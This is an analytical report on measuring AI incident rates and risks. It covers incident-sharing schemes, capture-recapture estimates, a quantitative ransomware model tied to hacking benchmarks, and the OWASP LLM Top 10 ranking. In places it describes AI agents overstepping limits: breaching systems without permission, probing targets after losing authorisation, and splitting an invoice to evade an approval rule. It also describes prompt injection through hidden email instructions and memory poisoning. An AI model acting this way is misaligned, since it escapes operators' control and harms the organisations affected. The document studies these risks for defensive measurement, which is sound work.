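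Companies that run AI models can also measure exposure directly, because they know how many people use the models. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate conversations about suicide only because OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had such conversations. A similar figure for fraud or malware would give the wholesaler the measure of exposure it lacks for attacks carried out with AI.

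But the provider decides what to publish. OpenAI gave some of its results only as graphs or relative changes. Google had published no equivalent figure for Gemini by May 2026, so the team had to assume that people used all chatbots in the same way. A provider also counts only the abuse it detects. If there are 1,000 fraudsters in each of two years and the provider's detection rate rises from 30% to 60%, the published number doubles from 300 to 600.

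### Voluntary sharing

Other schemes ask companies to share incidents in confidence. MITRE (2024) launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies. According to IT Brew (2024), an organisation that submits an incident can join a community with access to anonymised data on others. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) designed the records to follow an existing cybersecurity format, with details of the system, the attacker and how the incident was detected.

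The exchange gives companies a reason to report, but it is poorly suited to estimating incident rates. Companies with no incidents have nothing to submit, so the number of members is a poor measure of exposure. It is also unclear how many incidents companies have shared. In their May 2026 update, Cunningham and Dotter count new techniques, safeguards and case studies but not shared incidents.

A newer proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced it on 4 August as a draft for public comment, so it was not yet a working platform. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other organisations wrote the draft and modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports.

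Members would have to report three kinds of event, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026):

- an AI system gets into another organisation's system without permission
- an AI system breaches confidential information
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

Members would also report some near misses. A confidential first report would be due within four business days, a public factual report within 30 days where appropriate, and an account of the repairs within 90 days. Members would keep the evidence, including the agent's prompts, tool calls and permissions. The wholesaler's March leak would qualify as a breach of confidential information. A phone scam with a cloned voice would not obviously qualify, so SAFE would reveal more about attacks on AI and actions it takes without instruction than about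 crime.

The draft offers no legal protection to companies that report incidents, and Axios says the draft's supporters are relying on the cybersecurity field's habit of sharing information. That habit may not extend to a company's own mistakes. A bank loses little by warning others about a new phishing email, but a developer that reports that its agent broke into a customer's system may help the customer sue.

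Legal worries also affect the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of advanced AI developers. It shares information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties.

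*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a mandatory federal repository that would also accept anonymous reports and be linked to government registers of AI systems. The registers could help measure exposure, since they include systems that have never had an incident. But incidents per registered system would still be a crude rate, because one system may handle ten requests a day and another a million.

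### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many cases nobody recorded. Biologists use it to count animals, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They catch some animals, tag them, release them and later catch a second group. The smaller the share of tagged animals in the second group, the larger the population probably is compared with the first group.

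The same reasoning works for incidents. Suppose list A has 60 leaks, list B has 40, and six leaks are on both. List B contains 10% of the leaks on list A, so it probably contains about 10% of all leaks. Since it has 40, there must be about 400 in total:

total = leaks on A × leaks on B / leaks on both = 60 × 40 / 6 = 400

The lists contain only 94 different leaks, so about 306 are missing from both.

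Estimating the total from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list does not make a leak more or less likely to be on the other. Two databases that draw on the same news reports violate this condition. Suppose there are 400 leaks, but journalists wrote about only 100 of them. List A contains 60 of those 100 and list B contains 40, chosen independently. They will share about 24 leaks (100 × 0.6 × 0.4), and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the number of leaks in the news and leaves out the other 300.

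The problem is worse with RiskNet and the AI Incident Database, because Zhang and colleagues used the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as sources for RiskNet. Any overlap would therefore partly reflect how well they had copied the entries.

Mistakes in matching can instead make the estimate too high. If the analyst fails to recognise three of the six shared leaks in the first example, the estimate doubles to 800. Matches are easy to miss when one report names the company and the other describes it only as "a wholesaler". RiskNet's software found about 82% of the pairs of reports that described the same incident, but about half of its matches were wrong.

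Researchers have used more elaborate versions of the method on other incomplete records. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that the records contain 62% to 81% of deaths but only 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, so incidents with many deaths were more likely to be recorded. Its model groups incidents by how likely different sources are to report them. This removes some of the dependence between lists, but according to the study, some may remain.

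If AI incidents follow the same pattern, databases will make the average incident look more severe than it is. Suppose there are 10 severe leaks and 990 mild ones, and a database records 80% of the severe leaks but only 10% of the mild ones. It will contain 8 severe leaks and 99 mild ones. Severe leaks will make up 7.5% of the database but only 1% of all leaks.

The method might work better with lists from different kinds of sources, such as an anonymous survey and a provider's logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using it on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, but its data are all synthetic. Separate logs can also fail together, for example if one outage stops both.

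Confidential sharing can also make it harder to match incidents across databases. The wholesaler might agree to report its leak to MITRE only if MITRE removes its name, but an analyst may then be unable to tell whether the same leak is also in the AI Incident Database. A trusted organisation could match the original records privately and publish only the number of matches. The estimate would still leave out leaks that nobody noticed, because they had no chance of appearing on either list.

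## The case for modelling attacks that have not been recorded

Comparing two lists of incidents can show how many cases both have missed, but only for kinds of incident that have already happened. *Threat Modeling*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes an unprecedented case, a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid. It counts an attack as catastrophic if it causes a blackout that affects around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, so no database can supply a base rate for it.

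Someone still has to decide how much to spend on preventing an attack that has never been recorded. A risk register might rate it "medium", but a reader can't tell whether that means a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, or what evidence would change the rating. Supporters of explicit models prefer to list the steps an attacker has to take, estimate a range for each and calculate the result. An engineer who thinks one step is harder than the model assumes can adjust that number and see how much the result changes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that publishing specific numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree.

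Modelling an attack can help even before anyone adds numbers to the model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of a step at which attackers without AI rarely succeed. Once evaluators have used the model to identify that bottleneck, they know which ability to test. However, few such models exist. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* found few published explanations of how AI's hacking abilities might lead to harm, or how much harm they might cause.

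### An example with four inputs

Suppose 200 criminals send companies' AI assistants emails with hidden instructions, in order to steal data. Each criminal makes 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $400,000. That makes 1,000 attempts and 20 successes:

200 × 5 × 0.02 × $400,000 = $8 million a year

Nobody knows any of these numbers exactly. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each true value lies within a factor of three of the estimate. The number of criminals could be from 67 to 600, and the success rate from 0.7% to 6%. If all four inputs were at the top of their ranges, the loss would be 81 times higher (3⁴), or $648 million. But if the errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel out.

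A log-normal model treats an estimate that is three times too high as being as likely as one that is three times too low. On that model, the uncertainties combine as follows:

combined factor = 3^√4 = 9

The 90% range for the annual loss is therefore about $0.9 million to $72 million.

The $8 million is the median of this distribution, so the loss is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is much higher, at about $19.5 million, because losses can run far above $8 million but can't fall below zero. The mean is the right figure for comparing this risk with the expected annual loss from another. The model can also give the probability of exceeding a set loss, a form of result that *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* recommends. Here the chance of losing more than $50 million in a year is about 9%.

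Most real models are too complicated for a short formula, so researchers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of repetitions, the results show how likely each level of loss is.

The narrower range assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful here. If AI is more useful to criminals than expected, it could increase the number of criminals, their attempts, their success rate and the damage all at once. If the four errors were perfectly correlated, the range would be $0.1 million to $648 million.

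### A published model of ransomware

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They chose combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, favouring attacks that were already common and leaving out those they thought unrealistic or unlikely to benefit from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method.

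The most fully documented scenario is a ransomware attack on a business with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in an internet-connected system, steals data and encrypts the company's files. It then demands money to unlock the files and keep the data private. The team first estimated the annual loss such gangs would cause without useful help from AI.

To estimate the number of gangs, the team started with about 700 affiliates, groups or individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. It assumed that about 200 were ten-person gangs, that 40% of these gangs attacked businesses of this size, and that 40% of the gangs attacking such businesses both stole and encrypted data. About 29% of those would break in through a software flaw, which left roughly 10 gangs, with a range of 1 to 40.

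The team considered three figures for the number of attacks a gang attempts per year: 150, based on the working time an attack takes; 350, based on records of successful attacks; and 400, based on the income a gang needs to stay together. It chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

**Chance of success.** The steps come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hackers' tactics. Each percentage assumes that the gang has completed the previous step.

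| Step | What the gang has to do | Best estimate | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Break in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run its own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | Find the important machines and data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | Gather sensitive files | 90% | 75–95% |
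| Command and control | Stay in contact with its software | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Send the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | Encrypt the company's files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives a 6.4% chance of completing the whole attack.

The team put the average ransom at $550,000 and assumed that 30% of victims pay, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, bringing the loss to about $0.8 million.

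10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Readers can find weak points because the team shows its working. The figures of 350 and 400 attempts both assume a 10% chance of success. With the model's own 6.4%, they would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of its range. The figure of 350 also assumes that each gang member completes three or four attacks a year. Part of the evidence for this is that LockBit, once a leading ransomware operation, had about three victims a year per affiliate. But in the model, an affiliate is a whole gang. If three or four attacks were the gang's total, the same calculation would give 35 attempts instead of 350.

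The model also counts an attack as a failure if the gang steals the data but can't encrypt the files, although the victim may still suffer a serious loss. According to the table, one in five gangs that steal the data can't encrypt the files.

Murray and colleagues checked their result against known ransom payments. In the model, the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much per person, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims paid in 2024. This supports the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss.

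### From test results to probabilities

To add AI to the model, Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team matched each uncertain input to one of the two sets and chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each set. They then asked experts to suppose that an AI system could solve every task up to a certain one, and to estimate, for example, how likely a gang with that system would be to break in or how many gangs there would be.

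The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They answered again after a discussion led by superforecasters. Ten inputs and five tasks meant 50 estimates per person in each round, so the team used human experts only for the ransomware scenario.

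For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert then looked for implausible answers. The team also tried this on the ransomware scenario, where it could compare the model's answers with those of human experts. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower.

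The simulation picks one expert at a time and draws all the inputs from that person's ranges, so the answers of an expert who is pessimistic about everything are used together. This accounts for some of the correlation left out of the $8 million example.

These were the results for ransomware with the simulated experts:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
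|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves the hardest chosen tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million and the baseline of $102 million are not directly comparable, because one is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the other is a product of best guesses. When the team compared averages, AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Human experts predicted much larger increases for ransomware than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

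Linking the model to test results makes it easy to update. If the AI systems of late 2026 can solve the hardest chosen tasks, a reader can move to the second row without waiting for another survey. The accuracy of the update depends on how closely the tests relate to real attacks, and some of the links are weak. For example, the team used Cybench's cryptography puzzles to help predict the size of ransoms, although it doubted that the two were closely related.

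In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, the best AI of autumn 2025 appeared to *reduce* the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded some of the largest losses and lowered the average. A company that used these results to rank the nine attacks could therefore rank espionage lower partly because a language model gave narrower ranges.

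### Probabilistic risk assessment for a whole AI system

The ransomware model covers one kind of attack in detail. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, can cover many routes to harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a workbook for assessing an AI system.

Assessors go through the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what harm would become possible if that one feature were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same. They then trace the steps from the feature to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. An estimate might be broken down like this:

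chance of harm = chance that the ability exists × chance that someone misuses it, if it exists × chance of harm, if someone misuses it

Assessors also look for harm without an attacker. They consider what could happen if the system did something harmful competently, did something useful badly, or did both at once. An assistant that splits an invoice to avoid an approval rule would be doing both, because it is good at getting bills paid but bad at respecting limits. One assessment can therefore cover attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, and actions the AI takes without instruction.

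Assessors choose one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a factor of ten, rather than estimating an exact probability. They also choose one of six severity levels. Level 1 starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and level 6 at 500 million deaths. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of features, so that minor risks don't dilute a serious one. If assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the highest well-justified estimate counts.

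Wisakanto and colleagues use broad levels to avoid false precision, but the levels can put risks in the wrong order. Take two invented scenarios:

| | Scenario P | Scenario Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9% | 1.1% |
| Damage | $6 billion | $7 billion |
| Likelihood level | 7 | 7 |
| Severity level | 2 | 3 |
| Risk level | 5 | 6 |
| Expected loss | $540 million | $77 million |

Q ranks higher, although its expected loss is only a seventh of P's. Both chances fall between 1% and 10%, so they get the same likelihood level, but Q's $7 billion loss is just large enough for the next severity level.

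The severity table also seems to contain a mistake. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 equate one death with $10 million in damage, but level 4 starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which is only $1 million per death. The intended figure may have been $400 billion. A $100 billion loss would count as "severe" or "devastating" depending on which figure is right.

### False precision and the value of a measurement

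Critics of such models object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. The figure of $102 million, for example, rests on assumptions such as the share of gangs that use a certain method. A manager may remember the number without its range. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using their exact figures for decisions, although they think the results can help set priorities.

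Supporters of modelling unrecorded attacks point out that regulators already accept expert estimates when there are few records. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses such estimates to assess power plants. The comparison is limited because engineers can divide a power plant into parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves, while Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can divide a modern AI system in the same way.

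An alternative is to model the steps of an attack without assigning numbers to them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses flowcharts to trace the path from an AI system's abilities to events such as the release of a biological weapon, and then to the resulting harm. A flowchart can show where a safeguard would interrupt an attack, but not whether to fund that safeguard before another.

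The best reply to the charge of false precision is that sensitivity analysis of a model can identify which input to measure first. Suppose the number of criminals in the $8 million example is uncertain by a factor of ten, and each of the other three inputs by a factor of three. The table shows how much measuring any one input exactly would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate.

| What researchers measure | 90% range for the annual loss |
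|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.4 million to $159 million |
| The loss per success | $0.5 million to $129 million |
| The number of criminals | $1.2 million to $54 million |

Counting the criminals would help far more than studying the losses, which is hard to see from a register that says "medium".

But sensitivity analysis doesn't always identify one input as the main source of uncertainty. When Murray and colleagues examined the uncertainty in their nine models, they found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss all contributed similar amounts. Measuring only one of these would leave most of the uncertainty, so it makes sense to start with the easiest to measure.

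The loss per attack may be a good estimate to check. Murray and colleagues took their recovery costs from a survey by the security company Sophos, which asked companies about their most significant ransomware attack, so the figure may be too high for an ordinary one. Insurance claims could help check it, because an insurer knows how many policies it has sold and how much it has paid out.

Insurance claims would give an incomplete record, since they leave out losses that a policy excludes or that fall below the deductible. A claim file may also not record whether the attacker used AI. If insurers excluded losses caused by AI, they would lose a source of data on what those losses cost.

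A measurement is also worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Suppose a shared email filter could stop all the attacks in the original $8 million example. If the filter costs an industry group $500,000 a year, the group should buy it without further research, because even the low end of the range, $0.9 million, is more than the filter costs. If it costs $30 million a year, better data could change the decision.

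Sensitivity analysis can only test what is already in the model. The ransomware model leaves out any new defences that companies adopt in response to AI, and it assumes that every gang can get around an AI system's safeguards. Both could make the estimate too high, and the model's ranges don't account for either.

Attacks without any precedent are even harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues mostly estimate how much AI would increase an existing number of attackers and attempts. Their example is unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. Someone would have to estimate the number of future attackers directly. Murray and colleagues say that threats nobody has thought of yet need a different method.

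## Whether expert rankings match the incident record

Expert panels and attack models both rely on people's judgment of what attackers will do, which can be checked by comparing an expert ranking with recorded cases. Until August 2026, OWASP used only expert opinion to rank the risks to applications built on language models. Its new list also gives some weight to incident data. Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson, two leaders of the project, describe the comparison behind the list in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They found only weak agreement between the expert ranking and the incident record. For example, experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the record.

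### How the comparison worked

About 29 practitioners scored 20 risk categories by importance. Ten came from the 2025 list, six were new candidates, and four were narrower risks that OWASP counts as part of a broader one. Fewer people voted than the publicity suggests. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the list, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the vote as the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

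To build their incident record, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 entries from four public sources. Three (CVE, GitHub's advisory database and OSV) list software vulnerabilities, and the fourth is AIAAIC. They were able to label 6,639 entries, of which 6,297 came from the vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC.

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) classified each entry into one of the 20 categories or as "out of scope". To measure the errors, one person labelled 1,200 entries before and after seeing the models' answers. The person's first label differed from the models' consensus for 75% of entries, and the final label differed for 46% (553 entries). If both figures cover the same entries, the reviewer switched to the models' answer about 350 times. The reviewer may have been correcting real mistakes or may have deferred to the models too readily.

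### Correcting for wrong labels

A raw count of labels can mislead in two ways. Some entries in a category don't belong there, and some that do belong are elsewhere. *Precision* is the share of a category's labels that are correct, and *recall* is the share of its true cases that the labels find. Together they give an estimate of the true number:

estimated true cases = labelled cases × precision / recall

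The models achieved 93% precision for prompt injection but only 13% for weaknesses in embeddings, the numerical representations that help a system find relevant documents. If they put 100 entries in each category and found half of the true cases (50% recall), 93 of the prompt injection labels would be correct, which implies 186 true cases. Only 13 of the embedding labels would be correct, which implies 26.

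In the formula, low precision reduces the estimate and only low recall raises it, which contradicts Lambros and Wilson's statement that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections".

The recall estimate is the weaker part of the correction. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody had measured recall in the AIAAIC entries, so the study used an assumed value of about 1%. At that rate, each genuine entry represents about 100 cases, but the 90% range runs from 34 to nearly 2,000. Nobody had checked the precision of the AIAAIC labels either. A few news stories could therefore move a category far up the ranking.

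### Weak agreement and five large gaps

Lambros and Wilson compared the two rankings using a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. They could compare only 17 categories, because there was not enough data to place the other three. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the result is compatible with both chance-level and moderate agreement.

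These were the five largest disagreements, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Category | Place in the vote | Place in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of MCP tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised abuse of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Most of the ranges in the incident record are wide. Prompt injection could rank as high as fourth, which would be much closer to the experts' ranking.

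The two rankings agree on some categories. Both place sensitive information disclosure, such as an assistant revealing customer data, near the top and three of the narrower or newer categories near the bottom.

### Whether good defences explain the prompt injection gap

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to companies' efforts to prevent them. Its official document, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, says that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

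Defences are a poor explanation for a low count because 95% of the incident record comes from vulnerability databases, which can list a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it. EchoLeak, the Copilot weakness, has a CVE number although no attacker is known to have used it, and a mail filter that stops attacks does not remove that entry. Defences would lower the count only if they led developers to find and fix flaws before anyone published them.

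Statements from OWASP's own people also cast doubt on whether the defences are working. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security company, that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Wilson and Fogel could both be right and the defences could still be working if the effective ones are outside the model. For example, an assistant without permission to send email can't forward the customer file, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction to do so.

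Labelling may explain some of the gap. Each entry gets one category, so an injection that leaks data could be labelled as sensitive information disclosure. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge their main classifier put too many entries in that category. They also say many real cases combine injection with the exposure of a system's hidden instructions, which is a separate category. The correction for recall should recover some of these cases, but only if the human reviewer labelled them as injection.

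Even if the defence explanation is right, a high rank for prompt injection does not show where a company should spend additional money. Suppose a wholesaler's filter stops 990 of 1,000 attacks a year. The company should consider all 1,000 attacks when deciding whether to keep the filter, but only the ten that got through when deciding whether to buy a second one.

Incident counts could be low because the defences are working, which is Invicti's explanation, or because few attackers tried. Companies could distinguish the two by recording the attempts they block.

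### Whether deepfakes explain the misinformation gap

Lambros and Wilson attribute misinformation's high rank in the incident record to the many deepfakes and cases of AI-generated disinformation in AIAAIC. They suggest that experts ranked it lower because it overlaps with other categories and because many of the cases involve harm done with an AI system rather than a flaw in a language model.

The overlap does not explain much. The practitioners scored each risk separately, so similar categories did not take votes from each other. The experts also ranked weaponised abuse, one of the overlapping categories, even lower, in 17th place.

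The other reason is more convincing. When a fraudster makes a deepfake with a commercial video generator, a company cannot prevent it by securing its own chatbot. A practitioner who thinks deepfakes are dangerous could therefore reasonably score them low on a list for people who build applications. The mismatch between the expert ranking and the incident record would then come from what the list covers, not from different views of how dangerous deepfakes are.

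Lambros and Wilson say that weaponised abuse has 863 entries because they define it broadly enough to include disinformation and deepfakes. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 labelled entries in total, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from databases of software flaws, which are unlikely to include deepfakes. Either many of the labels are wrong, or most of the category is something other than disinformation and deepfakes.

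OWASP's official document makes a stronger claim about misinformation than Lambros and Wilson do. As quoted by Invicti, it says that a model's wrong answer becomes a wrong action when that answer drives a decision or a tool call, and that this happens more often than the vote implies. That may be true, but deepfakes are poor evidence for it because they do not show how often a coding agent acts on a fact it has made up. Lambros and Wilson estimate a 99% chance that the two rankings really disagree about misinformation, but warn that this figure does not measure how underrated the risk is.

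### Threats too new to have a record

Persistent memory poisoning means planting harmful content in the memory that an agent keeps between sessions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, and attackers can exploit those connections. Experts ranked these two threats fourth and seventh, but they tied for 16th in the incident record. Lambros and Wilson say that the record does not yet reflect these threats.

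This is plausible, and the ranges of 6 to 20 show that the data barely narrow down where either threat ranks. But the same gap could appear if experts overrated whatever they had recently read about, a bias that Lambros and Wilson mention. If the incident record is lagging, cases should rise sharply over the next year or two, even after allowing for the growth in the number of agents, which bias alone would not predict.

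Neither threat made the published list, despite the experts' concern. OWASP kept all six new candidates out of the top ten, including memory poisoning, which voters had ranked fourth.

### The 75/25 blend

The 2026 list weights the vote at 75% and the incident data at 25%. Lambros and Wilson put both on a common scale, combined them, and repeated this 16,000 times with different plausible values to see how much each risk's rank could change.

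A simpler calculation with the ranks alone shows how much the weights matter:

| Weight of vote / data | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 75 / 25 | 3.75 | 10.25 |
| 50 / 50 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 25 / 75 | 9.25 | 4.75 |

A lower number means a higher rank. Misinformation ranks above prompt injection once the data gets more than about 55% of the weight. The project leaders told ReversingLabs that they favoured the vote because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' judgment. That is a sensible precaution, but nobody had measured whether the vote or the data was more accurate.

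The study sorts the ten risks into three tiers, and OWASP's published list follows the same broad order:

| 2026 place | Risk | 2025 place | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Leading pair |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Leading pair |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Middle |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Middle |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Middle |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Tail |
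| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Tail |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Tail |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Tail |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Tail |

Prompt injection finished in the top three in 99% of the simulations and sensitive information disclosure in 95%. Which of the two came first depended on the blending method. The last four risks each reached the top five in fewer than 5% of the simulations, and the study does not rank them against each other because the data cannot separate them. The published list does rank them, so the exact place of improper output handling at the bottom means little.

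The study ranked three of the ten risks by expert vote alone: data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (attacks that run up a system's computing bill) and embedding weaknesses. Nearly all the cases of these risks came from one type of source, so the study could not cross-check their rates. The vote raised unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth, one of the biggest moves on the list.

### What the record counts

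Most of the study's "incidents" are vulnerabilities in the terms used for ranking risks. The number of advisories depends on how many products exist, how many researchers examine them and how willing developers are to publish. An open-source project that announces every flaw adds more entries than a company that quietly fixes its own servers. The comparison therefore mostly shows whether experts worry about the kinds of flaws that people publish.

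The study also put 2,394 entries, more than a third of the total, outside all 20 categories. Lambros and Wilson describe them as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as biased hiring tools and facial recognition errors. But at most 342 could have come from AIAAIC, so at least 2,052 came from vulnerability databases. Most are probably ordinary software flaws that the search found because they mentioned AI.

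The study is also unclear about how the ranking treats these entries. According to one part, the models' consensus put them out of scope. According to another, the main classifier never used "out of scope" and gave every entry a category, including the 38% of the hand-labelled set that fitted none. If the ranking uses those labels, it counts many entries it should exclude, although the study reports that correcting for this does not change the order.

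Lambros and Wilson used four other language models to test the incident ranking. They call the expert ranking "robust" because these models did not change it, but the experts' vote did not depend on how any model labelled the incidents. The main classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.863, compared with 0.691 to 0.744 for the four models, and its order of categories closely matched the human reviewer's (a rank correlation of 0.918, where 1 is identical). This suggests that the software sorts the entries much as one person would. It does not show that the entries represent real harm or that the experts are right.

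The four models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the test provides little evidence about what the best models of August 2026 could do. Agreement was much lower on a set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, where the labels matched the existing ones only 26% of the time. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that one person labelled the whole answer key and that the study still needs independent reviewers.

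The most basic limit of this comparison is that practitioners scored how important each risk is, but the record only measures how often incidents occur. Suppose one kind of flaw causes 500 incidents a year that cost $1,000 each, and another causes five that cost $1 million each. The first is 100 times as common, but the second costs ten times as much in total ($5 million compared with $500,000). An expert who ranks the second higher is right, but the comparison would count this as a disagreement with the record. Even a complete and perfectly labelled list of incidents could not show whether experts judge severity well unless it also recorded the harm.

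### What developers and researchers mention

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers describe with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which records harms rather than software flaws. For developers' views, they examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that people publish with AI models on Hugging Face. For researchers' views, they used 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository.

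| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxicity and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Attacks on AI systems and their vulnerabilities made up 6% of the researchers' risks but only 1% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation.

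The gap for developers is large, but it is based on how often they mention each risk, not on how they rank it. A developer who lists a model's technical limits does not necessarily think fraud matters less. Model cards also reveal little about developers' opinions. Of the 64,116 with a section on risk, about 85% contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the default template unchanged. Many others were copies, but copying does not seem to explain the developers' focus on bias and technical failures, because the shares were about the same after the team removed duplicates.

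A language model assigned the categories, and it agreed with human labels on the MIT risks 83% of the time. Its mistakes were concentrated in malicious use, misinformation and technical failures. Errors on that scale could explain a gap of 10% versus 13%, but probably not one of 4% versus 22%.

The incidents also come from news reports, and a fraud victim makes a better story than a flaw in a company's chatbot. Misinformation is more common than attacks on AI in both collections, but the gap is much smaller in RiskNet, the larger news-based collection, where Zhang and colleagues found 11.1% for false or misleading information and 9.1% for attacks on AI.

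Whether expert rankings match the incident record also depends on what the experts are asked. OWASP's voters ranked misinformation 13th among risks to language-model applications, while the 272 experts in the Delphi study, who considered harm to society, placed false information in their top five.

### Forecasting next year's counts and losses

A fairer test would be to ask experts for predictions that can be checked against the incident record. Before the year starts, they would estimate how many confirmed incidents a fixed group of companies will have in each category and how much those incidents will cost. The estimated number of incidents would test their judgment of frequency, and the estimated cost per incident would test their judgment of severity. At the end of the year, at least two people who had not seen the forecasts would independently label the incidents.

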